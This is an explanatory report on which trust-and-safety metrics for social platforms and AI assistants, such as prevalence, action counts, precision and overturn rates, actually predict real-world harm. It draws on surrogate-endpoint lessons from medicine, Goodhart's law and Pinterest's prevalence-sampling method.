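# Which Operational Safety Metrics Predict Fewer Real-World Harms

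## Safety operations and the figures they produce

Companies that run social platforms and AI assistants set rules on what people may post or ask for, and use staff and software to enforce them. The industry calls this work trust and safety. On social platforms, much of it is content moderation, which means removing material that breaks the rules or making it less visible. Companies record each step of this work and use the records to produce figures, such as how many posts they removed, how quickly they removed them, how many removals they reversed on appeal, and how much rule-breaking material people still saw.

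These figures mostly concern a service's rules, which can prohibit harmless posts and allow ones that do real damage. An improvement in any of them may therefore not reflect a fall in downstream harm, which is injury, loss or distress to people that follows from what happened on the service. How closely a figure relates to harm depends first on which stage of the safety work produces it.

### A post on a social platform

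Suppose a user uploads a video that urges viewers to attack a named person. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the UK communications regulator Ofcom published after two years of talks with six companies about such cases, describes what usually happens next. Software compares the upload with databases of known violations and blocks any match. A new video matches nothing, so it goes live, typically within seconds. The recommender, the software that chooses what each user sees next, may then show it to a dozen people or to a million.

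The company can learn of the video from a viewer's report or from a classifier, a program trained to recognise a type of violation. If the classifier's confidence is very high, the platform may delete the video at once, as Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues explain in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), drawing on their work at Facebook. Otherwise the video goes to human reviewers, and the platform may show it lower in users' feeds in the meantime. The deployed AI on a platform is therefore the classifier, which finds violations, and the recommender, which largely determines how many people see them.

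Reviewers work through a queue that never really empties, so the order in which they review items affects a company's safety figures. Ofcom imagines two items waiting. One is a post that is very probably vicious hate speech, with 100 viewers an hour. The other is a milder, less certain case with 10,000 viewers an hour and rising. Reviewing the surest violations first removes the most items, while reviewing the most-viewed items first spares the most viewers, so the same staff can improve one figure while worsening the other in the same hour.

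If a reviewer finds that the video breaks the rules, the company removes it and may also penalise the uploader, who can usually appeal. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Appealed content*, a post under appeal stays hidden while another reviewer looks at it. If that reviewer thinks it should be restored, a different one makes the final decision.

The removal adds one to the action count, the number of items or accounts that the company removed, restricted or banned. The total depends on the counting rules. Under those in Meta's *Content actioned*, deleting a post with four photos counts as five actions on Facebook but one on Instagram, and uploads that software blocks before publication do not count. The action rate expresses the count as a share of items posted, detected or reported, but definitions vary. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional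 Association (TSPA), uses the number of reviews the company has closed as the denominator. Halevy and colleagues use the term for the share of actions that began with AI placing an item in the review queue.

The proactive rate is the share of actioned items that the company found, for example with a classifier, before any user reported them. A video that nobody catches doesn't affect the rate, because the rate counts only actioned items.

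Time-to-action is the delay before the company acts, and the starting point varies. If a video is posted at 9 a.m., a viewer reports it at 2 p.m., and the company removes it at 4 p.m., the delay is two hours from the report or seven hours from posting. TSPA calls the first figure response time and the second time to action. A company that quotes only response time leaves out the five hours before the report.

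The overturn rate comes from the last step: it is the share of appealed decisions that the company reverses.

Prevalence is estimated from a sample of views, not from counts of removals or appeals. Reviewers label what people saw, and the company reports the share of views that went to rule-breaking material. Facebook (2019) lists several reasons a view can count toward that share: the company caught the post only after people had seen it, left it up while it waited for review, wrongly cleared it, or never noticed it. Prevalence includes all of these failures without distinguishing between them.

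### A conversation with an AI assistant

Now suppose a user asks ChatGPT for help in planning the same attack. The first safeguard is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse to give instructions that could enable violence while still discussing violence for factual or historical purposes, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The main difference from a platform is that the deployed AI writes half of the exchange, so the failure can lie in its reply as well as in the user's request. On a platform, another user makes the harmful material and the company's AI finds it or spreads it.

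At OpenAI, classifiers and other automated tools scan conversations, and trained staff read the flagged ones along with the surrounding messages. Staff can dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate it, and users can appeal bans. If staff see an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Anthropic can also intervene during a conversation with its assistant, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its classifiers are Claude models, and when one detects, for example, an attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it.

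Some of the platform figures are much less informative in this setting. A private conversation normally has one human reader, who also wrote the request and is unlikely to report it. OpenAI accepts reports of chats that users have shared, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. For other chats, a proactive rate would be near 100% almost by construction. Time-to-action also means something different, because the reply arrives within seconds and a ban an hour later can only affect what the user asks next.

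Companies still report the number of actions they take, usually counted by account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That is an overturn rate of about 11%. Some companies divide reversals by all decisions instead of by appeals, which here would give about 0.4%. Readers can't tell from either percentage how many of the bans concerned anything dangerous, since Anthropic also acts against accounts for breaches such as using the service from an unsupported region.

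### Precision and recall

Two further figures, precision and recall, measure how well a company distinguishes violations from other content. Precision is the share of actioned items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the company actioned.

| | Breaks the rules | Within the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company acts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Company leaves it up | 20 | 940 | 960 |
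| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 posts that the company handled correctly, is 97%, only two percentage points above the 95% it would score by removing nothing.

The other figures for the same batch can diverge just as widely. If the classifier found 36 of the 40 actioned posts before any user did, the proactive rate is 90%, even though 20 violations are still up. If eight authors appeal and four win, the overturn rate is 50%, although only a quarter of the removals were wrong. If the posts drew 100,000 views and 200 of those were of violating posts, prevalence is 0.2%, although 5% of the posts broke the rules.

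Raising a classifier's recall usually lowers its precision, because a company that sets it to flag more doubtful cases will catch more violations but also more innocent posts. Halevy and colleagues write that platforms generally favour recall at this stage and leave the final decision to reviewers. The trade-off is harsher when the target is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) illustrates this with medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a test that is right 99% of the time will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one.

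Meta now publishes precision for Facebook and Instagram, which is the share of items it acted on that had broken a rule. It estimates this by having people relabel a sample of those items. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one in eleven of the items that Facebook acted on had broken no rule.

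### Operational and evaluation metrics

The figures so far fall into two groups, which Max Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls operational and evaluation metrics. An operational metric is a count or duration that safety work itself generates, such as removals, appeals or hours to a decision. An evaluation metric needs a separate judgement of whether decisions were right. Precision, recall and prevalence need one because a log of removals doesn't show which removals were mistakes. The overturn rate seems borderline because a second reviewer rechecks the decision, but only if the user whose post was removed appeals, so the rate does not describe removals in general.

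Davy, who worked as a trust and safety data scientist at Canva before joining the Oxford Internet Institute, uses Meta's own numbers to show the problem. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, detection might have improved, or Meta might have begun wrongly removing more posts. The number of appeals stayed level while the number of successful ones more than doubled, which suggests at least some extra mistakes. The logs are not enough to work out how many, because people differ greatly in whether they appeal. Meta published no precision figures at the time, although an expert panel it commissioned had asked for them in 2019.

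Davy compares this gap to the "dark figure" in crime statistics, the unreported crimes missing from official totals. Recorded burglaries may rise because there are more burglaries or because more victims call the police. Criminologists get around this by asking people in surveys whether they have been victims. Davy argues that platforms have an easier task because they hold a record of everything on the service and can sample it at any time.

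Sampling costs money, though, which partly explains why most public reports consist mainly of operational figures. Safety operations produce counts at almost no extra cost, whereas measuring prevalence requires skilled reviewers to label large samples that yield few removals, which is why TSPA calls it a premium metric. Large removal totals are also an easy way for a company to tell the public that it is doing something.

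Many companies' safety reports, including Meta's, began voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires online services to report on their moderation. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the law's stricter rules for very large services (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). Some figures also serve as internal targets. Facebook (2021) described prevalence as the way it measures its own work, and YouTube uses a similar figure, the violative view rate, as its main internal measure. A target deserves closer scrutiny than a number compiled only for a report, because staff will direct their effort towards whatever improves it.

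### From a broken rule to harm

Davy's comparison leaves out one difference between crime surveys and company samples. People answering a crime survey report what happened to them, while a reviewer labeling a sample of posts decides only whether each one broke a rule. A post leads to harm in four stages: it breaks a rule, someone is exposed to it, the person has a bad experience, and harm follows. In the example, the user posts the video, people watch it, the named person finds out and is frightened, and someone carries out the attack.

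Most of the figures concern the first link. Action count, action rate, proactive rate, precision, recall and overturn rate measure which items broke the rules and what the company did about them. Time-to-action falls between the first link and the second, since faster removal leaves less time for people to see a post, though slow removal does little harm if nobody sees it. Prevalence belongs to the second link. Facebook justified it by arguing that content does harm by being seen, and compared it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The comparison is good, but air-quality readings are informative because medical research has separately established what nitrogen dioxide does to people, and prevalence needs equivalent evidence about posts.

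Surveys that ask users about bad experiences provide data on the third link. Data on the fourth is mostly found outside a company's records, in sources such as hospital files, police reports and bank statements.

Measures of exposure can also miss harm. Human traffickers avoid attention, so the number of views is little guide to the damage they do. Halevy and colleagues acknowledge that child-safety violations are too rare for prevalence to measure, and the same post may trouble one viewer far more than another. With an assistant, the person who gets hurt may never see the conversation. The target of the planned attack has no exposure to count, because only the user, who may act on the reply, has read it.

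When the user is the person at risk, even breaches can be hard to identify. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI calls this prevalence, but it counts people in distress, who have not necessarily broken any rule and whom the assistant may have helped or harmed. The rate at which the model's replies fell short of OpenAI's own standard for such conversations is closer to a measure of breaches. OpenAI estimated that it had cut this rate by 65%.

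## What it takes for a metric to predict harm

OpenAI estimates that it cut substandard replies to suicidal users by 65%. This would mean less self-harm only if three things were true. First, replies graded substandard must really be bad ways to answer someone in danger (construct validity). Second, the rate of these replies must rise and fall with self-harm among users (predictive validity). Third, lowering the rate must itself reduce self-harm. The rate would then be a valid surrogate measure, a quicker or easier measure that people can safely track in place of the outcome.

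Changing a metric may not reduce harm, even if the metric is measured accurately and predicts harm well. The number of ambulances at a road crash is easy to count and predicts how many people are seriously injured, but sending fewer ambulances would not prevent any injuries.

### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought ideas about measurement from the social sciences to computing. It starts from the idea that much of what people want to measure cannot be observed directly. Researchers infer a person's socioeconomic status, for example, from something they can observe, such as income. This assumes that income reflects status, which is false for a wealthy artist who earns little. The harmfulness of a post cannot be observed directly either, so companies use rule-breaking as a stand-in for it in their figures.

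A stand-in measure can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. US health providers use software to choose the patients with the greatest needs for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses, but many of the models predict future costs instead. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. Similarly, if a rule for identifying bullying leaves out most of what victims would call bullying, the resulting figure will be misleading even if reviewers apply the rule correctly every time.

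Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. These include whether a measure covers everything its name implies and whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Agreement proves little when the measures share a flaw. Reoffending risk scores based on arrest records will probably agree with one another, but all of them miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, two platforms whose rules have the same gap could report similar prevalence and both be wrong about harm. Predictive validity is another of the seven aspects, but some disciplines treat it separately. Treating it separately is more useful for safety metrics, because a crude figure may forecast harm better than a careful one.

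A metric also has to be reliable, meaning it gives roughly the same result when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whose score from a statistical model of teaching quality rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next.

Researchers have lately found similar weaknesses in safety benchmarks, the standard sets of test cases that developers use to score AI models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) summarises work by Ren and colleagues showing that scores on many of these benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A higher score may therefore mean only that a model is more capable overall. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe, and reports that a rule that always answers "unsafe" scored higher than five of the systems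 tested. The likely reason is the scoring formula, F1, which combines precision and recall and gives no credit for recognising safe cases. If half the cases are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" produces a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 79% of them, the main result was a pass or failure rate, which can count a rude reply and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues also point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve harm. Nobody has established what a toxicity score of 0.48 or 0.23 corresponds to in users' lives.

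One proposal is to multiply a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often users make that request. Suppose a model complies with 5% of requests for malware and 1% of requests for dangerous diets. If users ask about diets ten times as often, the model will give twice as many bad replies about diets as about malware. The result estimates users' exposure to bad replies, but not how often that exposure leads to harm.

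### What medicine learned about surrogates

Medical researchers have studied that kind of step for decades because trials that wait for patients to die are slow and expensive. Blood pressure is a well-known example of a measure that works. Lowering high blood pressure brings no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that it reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Trials of a new blood-pressure drug therefore only have to show that it lowers blood pressure, as Ellenberg explained in *Surrogate endpoints* (1993).

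Irregular heartbeats once looked just as promising as a metric, but two drugs that reduced them increased deaths. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned 1,498 such patients, all of whom had already had fewer extra beats on treatment, to one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

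Ellenberg describes two ways in which a surrogate can mislead. A treatment can improve the surrogate while causing harm in another way, as in CAST, or it can help patients without changing the surrogate. For example, interferon gamma protected patients with a rare immune disorder from serious infections, although the laboratory markers that doctors expected to change did not. Both could happen on a platform. A strict self-harm filter might reduce views of rule-breaking posts but also remove posts in which people in recovery support each other. Stopping unknown adults from messaging children might prevent abuse without changing the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts.

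In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out formal criteria for a surrogate, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, restate. Let Z be the intervention, S the possible surrogate and T the outcome that matters, and let λ be the rate at which T occurs among people who have not yet experienced it. Three conditions must then hold:

- The surrogate predicts the outcome, so λ(T | S) ≠ λ(T).
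- Among people with the same value of S, the outcome occurs at the same rate with or without the intervention, so λ(T | S, Z) = λ(T | S).
- Whenever the intervention changes S, it also changes the average risk of T.

For a platform, Z might be a stricter classifier, S the number of self-harm posts a user sees, and T a hospital admission for self-harm. The second condition means that the classifier affects admissions only by changing how many of those posts users see. This condition failed in CAST. If the drugs had worked only by suppressing extra beats, fewer of the patients taking them should have died.

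Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, consider that condition essentially impossible to verify. The best practical evidence comes from many randomised trials that measured both surrogate and outcome, because researchers can then check whether the interventions that moved one most also moved the other most. Even for a good surrogate, researchers need to estimate how much the outcome changes when the surrogate changes by a given amount. In one analysis, breast screening cut advanced cancers by 24% and breast cancer deaths by 41%. In a large US trial of lung scans, advanced cancers fell by 21% and lung cancer deaths by 20%. Webb and colleagues add that by the time researchers have enough trials to validate a surrogate, they have little need for it.

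Their review also shows that the share of severe cases can fall while their number stays the same. In two trials, chest X-rays found more lung cancers, and the proportion that surgeons could not remove fell because the total had grown. The number they could not remove did not change, and neither did the death rate. Similarly, a company that starts catching more minor violations can lower the share that are severe without preventing any severe ones.

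Evidence about individuals is weaker than evidence from interventions. If people who see many self-harm posts are more likely to harm themselves, the posts may be a cause, or people already in distress may look for them and the recommender may then show them more. Weir and Taylor quote British guidance on assessing treatments under which an association among patients is not sufficient, particularly when it comes from a single trial.

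Results for one intervention or group are also a poor guide to others. Ellenberg warns, as do Webb and colleagues, that a surrogate may work for one treatment and fail for another. Failures should be generalized with the same care. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST result too broadly, extending it to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

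### When a few people see most of the harmful material

Prevalence is an average over all views, so it doesn't show how many rule-breaking posts each person sees. On a platform with 100 million views a day, a prevalence of 0.1% means 100,000 views of rule-breaking posts. Those views could come from 50,000 people who see one such post each and 500 people who see 100 each. If harm starts at 50 of these views a day, only the 500 people are harmed.

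If the company chose between two possible changes by their effect on prevalence, it would choose the one that prevents no harm. Replacing all the scattered single views with views of something harmless would halve prevalence to 0.05% but prevent no harm, because only the 500 heavy viewers were at risk. Cutting each heavy viewer to 49 views would replace 25,500 views and lower prevalence only to 0.0745%, but it would prevent all of the harm.

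The result depends on the assumption about when harm starts. The table compares it with two others.

| Assumption about harm | Replace all scattered views (prevalence 0.05%) | Cut heavy viewers to 49 (prevalence 0.0745%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50 views | Prevents none | Prevents all |
| Every view does equal harm | Prevents 50% | Prevents 25.5% |
| The first view does all the harm | Prevents 99% | Prevents none |

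If every view does equal harm, prevalence is an ideal measure because harm is proportional to it. If only a person's first view does harm, as might be true of a video of a relative's death, replacing the scattered views protects 50,000 of the 50,500 people affected, and the fall in prevalence understates the benefit. The right assumption probably differs between kinds of material, and finding it requires evidence about people, such as results from field experiments that change what users see.

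Medical statisticians sometimes calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in a surrogate that justifies expecting a benefit. If harm starts at 50 views, that threshold is very high here, because only a fall in prevalence of more than 75% would guarantee that somebody was better off. The company could cut prevalence by 75% by replacing all the scattered views and half of what the heavy viewers see, and all 500 heavy viewers would still reach 50 views.

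Separate figures for the most exposed people would reveal much of this. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for courts to monitor platforms that lose or settle lawsuits over harm to children. The platforms' reports would include separate results for their most active users, such as the top 1% or 0.1%. But time spent on a service is an imperfect guide to exposure, because one person can watch cookery videos for hours while another sees 100 self-harm posts in twenty minutes. A count of people above a given level of exposure to harmful content would be more informative.

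### Why it is hard to check against harm itself

The worst outcomes are so rare that counting injuries may not show whether harm falls when the metric does. Suppose a service contributes to an average of 40 severe injuries a year, and a new safeguard reduces the risk by 10%, lowering the expected number to 36. If the injuries occur independently, the standard deviation of a yearly count is the square root of its average, or about 6.3 for an average of 40. Even with no change in the risk, the count would therefore be between about 28 and 52 in 19 years out of 20.

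A real improvement of four injuries is too small to stand out from that variation. About three times in ten, the count would rise in the year after the safeguard came in. Researchers would need about 1,500 injuries before the change and nearly as many after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% fall from luck. At 40 injuries a year, that would take roughly 37 years of data from before the change and another 37 from after it. Only a large effect, such as halving the risk, would usually show up within a year.

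Slow effects and outside causes also make it hard to establish whether a metric predicts harm. Lubin and colleagues note that companies' experiments typically last weeks at most, while effects on well-being can take six months or more to develop, and that much of what affects a person's mental health happens away from the platform. They propose that companies keep a holdout group of users who receive no product updates for six or twelve months, and compare it with everyone else. They also suggest tracking intermediate indicators, such as bad experiences that users report, which change sooner than health does. Such indicators would make experiments more practical, but each is itself a surrogate and needs evidence linking it to later harm.

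Industrial safety has a similar problem with a much older metric, the total recordable incident rate, which US companies have used to judge their safety for about 50 years. It is the number of work injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 people) that are serious enough to need, for example, medical treatment beyond first aid. Clients use it to choose contractors, and companies use it to evaluate managers. A cut that needs four stitches counts the same as a death, and near misses are left out, even those that could have killed someone.

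*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than a decade of monthly records from ten construction companies. It found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) was random, and that predicting future rates reasonably well took at least 100 months of data. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours would report a rate of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. If it had two injuries over the next 200,000 hours, the doubling would be no evidence that its safety had got worse. AI developers often leave out such intervals too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 AI benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

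Hallowell and colleagues also found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths. They conclude that the two have different causes, but the data cannot establish this, because deaths are so rare that a study of ten companies could have missed a modest link. The result still seriously challenges the old belief that minor and fatal accidents occur in a fixed ratio and share the same causes, so that preventing the minor ones also prevents deaths.

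Anyone who takes a fall in rule-breaking posts as a sign of fewer severe injuries is making a similar assumption. A large platform's figures can be based on millions of posts or views, so chance affects them less than it affects injury rates, but even a very precise figure can be only weakly related to severe harm.

### Goodhart's law

A metric that tracks harm can stop doing so once it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The metric may have changed mainly because the underlying problem changed, but once people are trying to improve it, they have a reason to look for the easiest way to do so, which may leave the problem untouched.

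Jacobs and Wallach give the example of many US school districts that scored teachers on changes in their students' test results and used the scores in decisions about resources and jobs. Schools responded by manipulating their scores, and teachers taught to the test, so higher scores became weaker evidence of better teaching.

A platform could also improve its score on a safety metric by cleaning up only the content being tested. *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content* (Resnick, Wu and Park, 2023) examines a measure produced by TrustLab, which commissioned the review. TrustLab pays people to search platforms for sensitive topics and reports the share of the top five results that are harmful. A platform might recognise these accounts, because they search a lot but rarely post or like anything, and clean up only the results they receive. Resnick and colleagues compare this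 to Volkswagen programming diesel engines to switch on emission controls only during tests. A platform could also clean up only the searches that TrustLab repeats. Resnick and colleagues suggest checking for this by adding new searches on the same topics each time. If the repeated searches return much less harmful material than the new ones, the platform may be optimising for the test.

A metric can also stop tracking harm without any cheating. A company that narrows a rule for good reasons will lower its measured prevalence even if users see the same posts. In the example of the 500 heavy viewers, staff with a prevalence target could honestly spend a year removing the scattered views and report that they had halved the problem.

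Not every target fails in this way. Resnick and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to stop a platform from focusing on the topics it knows a test will cover. They propose making the list of topics so broad that cleaning up the results for all of them would be significant progress. Internal targets are likewise safest when the easiest way to meet them is to prevent harm.

### Tests for a safety metric

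Safety metrics are unlikely to meet Prentice's criteria in full, and Webb and colleagues describe a more realistic standard. They call a measure a useful proxy if an improvement in it gives good reason to expect an improvement in the outcome, even when the size of the benefit is uncertain. They also see a use for measures that work only in the negative, where no change in the measure is good evidence of no meaningful change in the outcome. Five questions help to establish whether a safety metric reaches either standard:

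1. What exactly does the figure count, and how much of the harm that its name suggests does it leave out?
2. How much could it change through chance, label errors or new counting rules while users' experience stayed the same?
3. Has it risen and fallen with a separate measure of harm, such as hospital records, over time or across services?
4. When a company deliberately changed it, did harm change too? Randomised experiments provide the best evidence, but a result for one kind of material or intervention may not hold for another.
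5. Could a company improve it without making anyone safer, for example by narrowing a rule or by reducing exposure only among people who were not at risk?

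## How prevalence is estimated and what it leaves out

Companies count views when they estimate prevalence because a few posts reach millions of people and many reach nobody. Of the videos YouTube removed in the last three months of 2019, 64.7% had not been viewed. A count of rule-breaking videos would give each of these the same weight as a viral one. In Facebook's sample of views, a post with a million views is a million times as likely to appear as a post with one.

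### Published figures

YouTube's reviewers check a sample of the videos that people watched, and Google's *Transparency Report* gives the resulting violative view rate as a range. The rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024, or from about one view in 150 to one in 1,200. Between the second and third quarters of 2021 it halved, from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%. YouTube refines its method over time, but its public log of changes has no entry between June 2020 and September 2022, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2021 drop came from better enforcement rather than changes in measurement.

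YouTube's violative view rate covers only videos, and it omits spam and most livestreams. YouTube warns that the rate's published range accounts for sampling error but not reviewer mistakes. Snap also publishes a violative view rate for Snapchat, based on its own rules.

Meta reports prevalence separately for different kinds of violation. For the second quarter of 2026, it estimated the prevalence of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, and the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%. At the Facebook rate for graphic content, someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day would see a prohibited graphic post every two or three days on average.

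Facebook's rate for graphic content alone is more than double YouTube's rate for violations of nearly all its rules at the end of 2024. This doesn't show that Facebook is more harmful, because the two companies prohibit different things and scrolling past a post is a different experience from watching a video.

A percentage also doesn't show growth in total views. The NZ Herald reported that when YouTube introduced its rate, it declined to say how many times people had watched the offending videos. If users watch 25% more videos in total but the same number of violating ones, the rate falls by 20%.

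### How Pinterest takes its sample

Pinterest, a service for sharing and saving images, has estimated prevalence every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how. They define prevalence, θ, as

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views that post j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. If three posts receive 900, 90 and 10 views and only the last breaks the rule, prevalence is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%.

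Pinterest knows every C from its logs, but finding every Y would require labelling tens of millions of posts a day. It could instead sample posts in proportion to views, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 labels would turn up only about ten violations, too few for a stable daily estimate.

Pinterest therefore makes risky posts more likely to enter the sample. Its classifiers already give each post a risk score, and a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by that score. Suppose a service has a million views a day. Posts with a score of 0.9 receive 100,000 of them, and posts with a score of 0.1 receive the other 900,000. One thousand views go to violating posts, all with a score of 0.9, so the true prevalence is 0.1%. Multiplying views by scores gives both groups a weight of 90,000, so a sample of 10,000 will contain about 5,000 draws from each. One in a hundred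 high-score views is of a violating post, so the sample will contain about 50 violations instead of ten.

The raw rate in this sample is 0.5%, five times too high. To correct it, Pinterest divides each draw by its probability of selection, pᵢ:

estimated θ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

In the example, a high-score view was nine times as likely to enter the sample as a low-score one, so it now counts one-ninth as much. The 50 violations count as about 5.56, and the 10,000 draws count as 5,000 ÷ 9 + 5,000, or about 5,556. Dividing the first total by the second gives 0.1% again.

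The extra violations make the estimate more precise. With ten violations in the sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04% to 0.16%, and with 50, from about 0.07% to 0.13%. In a year of daily use at Pinterest, the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

Reweighting works only if every post has some chance of selection, because the estimate would otherwise miss violating posts that could never enter the sample. Pinterest therefore adds a small constant to every score and gives posts that have no score yet the day's median. Favouring risky posts too strongly also makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power in a simulation, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary scores. A few low-score posts had such large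 weights that the estimate depended on whether the sample included them.

In this design, the scores from the company's own classifiers affect only which posts enter the sample, and the reweighting removes their influence on the estimate. In another simulation, a badly degraded classifier widened the confidence interval by 63% but biased the estimate by less than 0.3%. The prevalence estimate can therefore include violations that the enforcement classifiers miss, as long as whoever labels the sample recognises them.

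### Labels from a language model

Labelling used to be the slow and expensive part of estimating prevalence. Pinterest now gives each sampled post to a language model that interprets text and images, along with a specialist-reviewed description of the rule. The model returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. This costs about 95% less than human review and lets Pinterest measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. After launch, it keeps sending a random part of the sample to human reviewers.

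People make labelling mistakes too. Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers' labels with labels settled by specialists, and a majority vote of three people beat a single reviewer by about three points on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. A vote of three language models came within two points of the single reviewer. Individual models varied much more, with recall in one policy area ranging from 14 points below the reviewer's to 4 points above it. If a company replaced one of those models with another, its prevalence figure could jump even though users saw the same posts.

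Models can differ even on whether a sentence is hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes had seven AI systems classify 1.3 million generated sentences, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. The systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, interests and class.

### Small errors in a rare percentage

For rare violations, even an excellent labeller can produce a badly wrong figure. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1%. The labeller has a recall of 0.9, so it recognises 90% of violating views, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one harmless view in a thousand. A million views would produce these labels:

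| | Labelled a violation | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Within the rule | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

Measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the truth, and more than half of the supposed violations are harmless. In symbols, with recall r and false positive rate f,

measured θ = rθ + f(1 − θ) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.001899.

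Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the prevalence estimate by at most a tenth. False positives distort it far more because there are 999 harmless views for every violating one. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct these errors.

The error also distorts trends. If the company halved true prevalence to 0.05%, the measured figure would fall only from 0.19% to about 0.145%. If instead the false positive rate doubled after a change of model, the figure would rise to 0.29% with no change in what users saw.

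A company that knows its labeller's error rates can work backwards with the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured θ − f) / (r − f) = (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001

This recovers the true 0.1%, but f is hard to estimate. If specialists recheck 10,000 harmless views, they should find about ten false positives, but they could find four or sixteen by chance, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.17%. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when the estimated false positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of measured prevalence. It also treats sudden rises as suspect until specialists have checked the posts that most influence the estimate.

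Meta has attributed several rises in reported prevalence to changes in measurement. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to improved measurement and denied that views had increased. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported further rises, including in nudity and graphic content on Facebook and Instagram and in bullying on Facebook. It attributed them largely to reviewer training and new review procedures, which had changed how staff labelled the samples. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave the same explanation for another rise in Instagram nudity at the end of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier figures were too low, and comparing the two periods gives little evidence of whether users were better off.

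In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would also reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. The following report showed nudity on Facebook falling by about a third over six months, which Meta credited to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. Meta may well be right, but a company that changes its enforcement and its measurement at about the same time needs to label the same posts with both the old and new measurement methods to separate the two effects.

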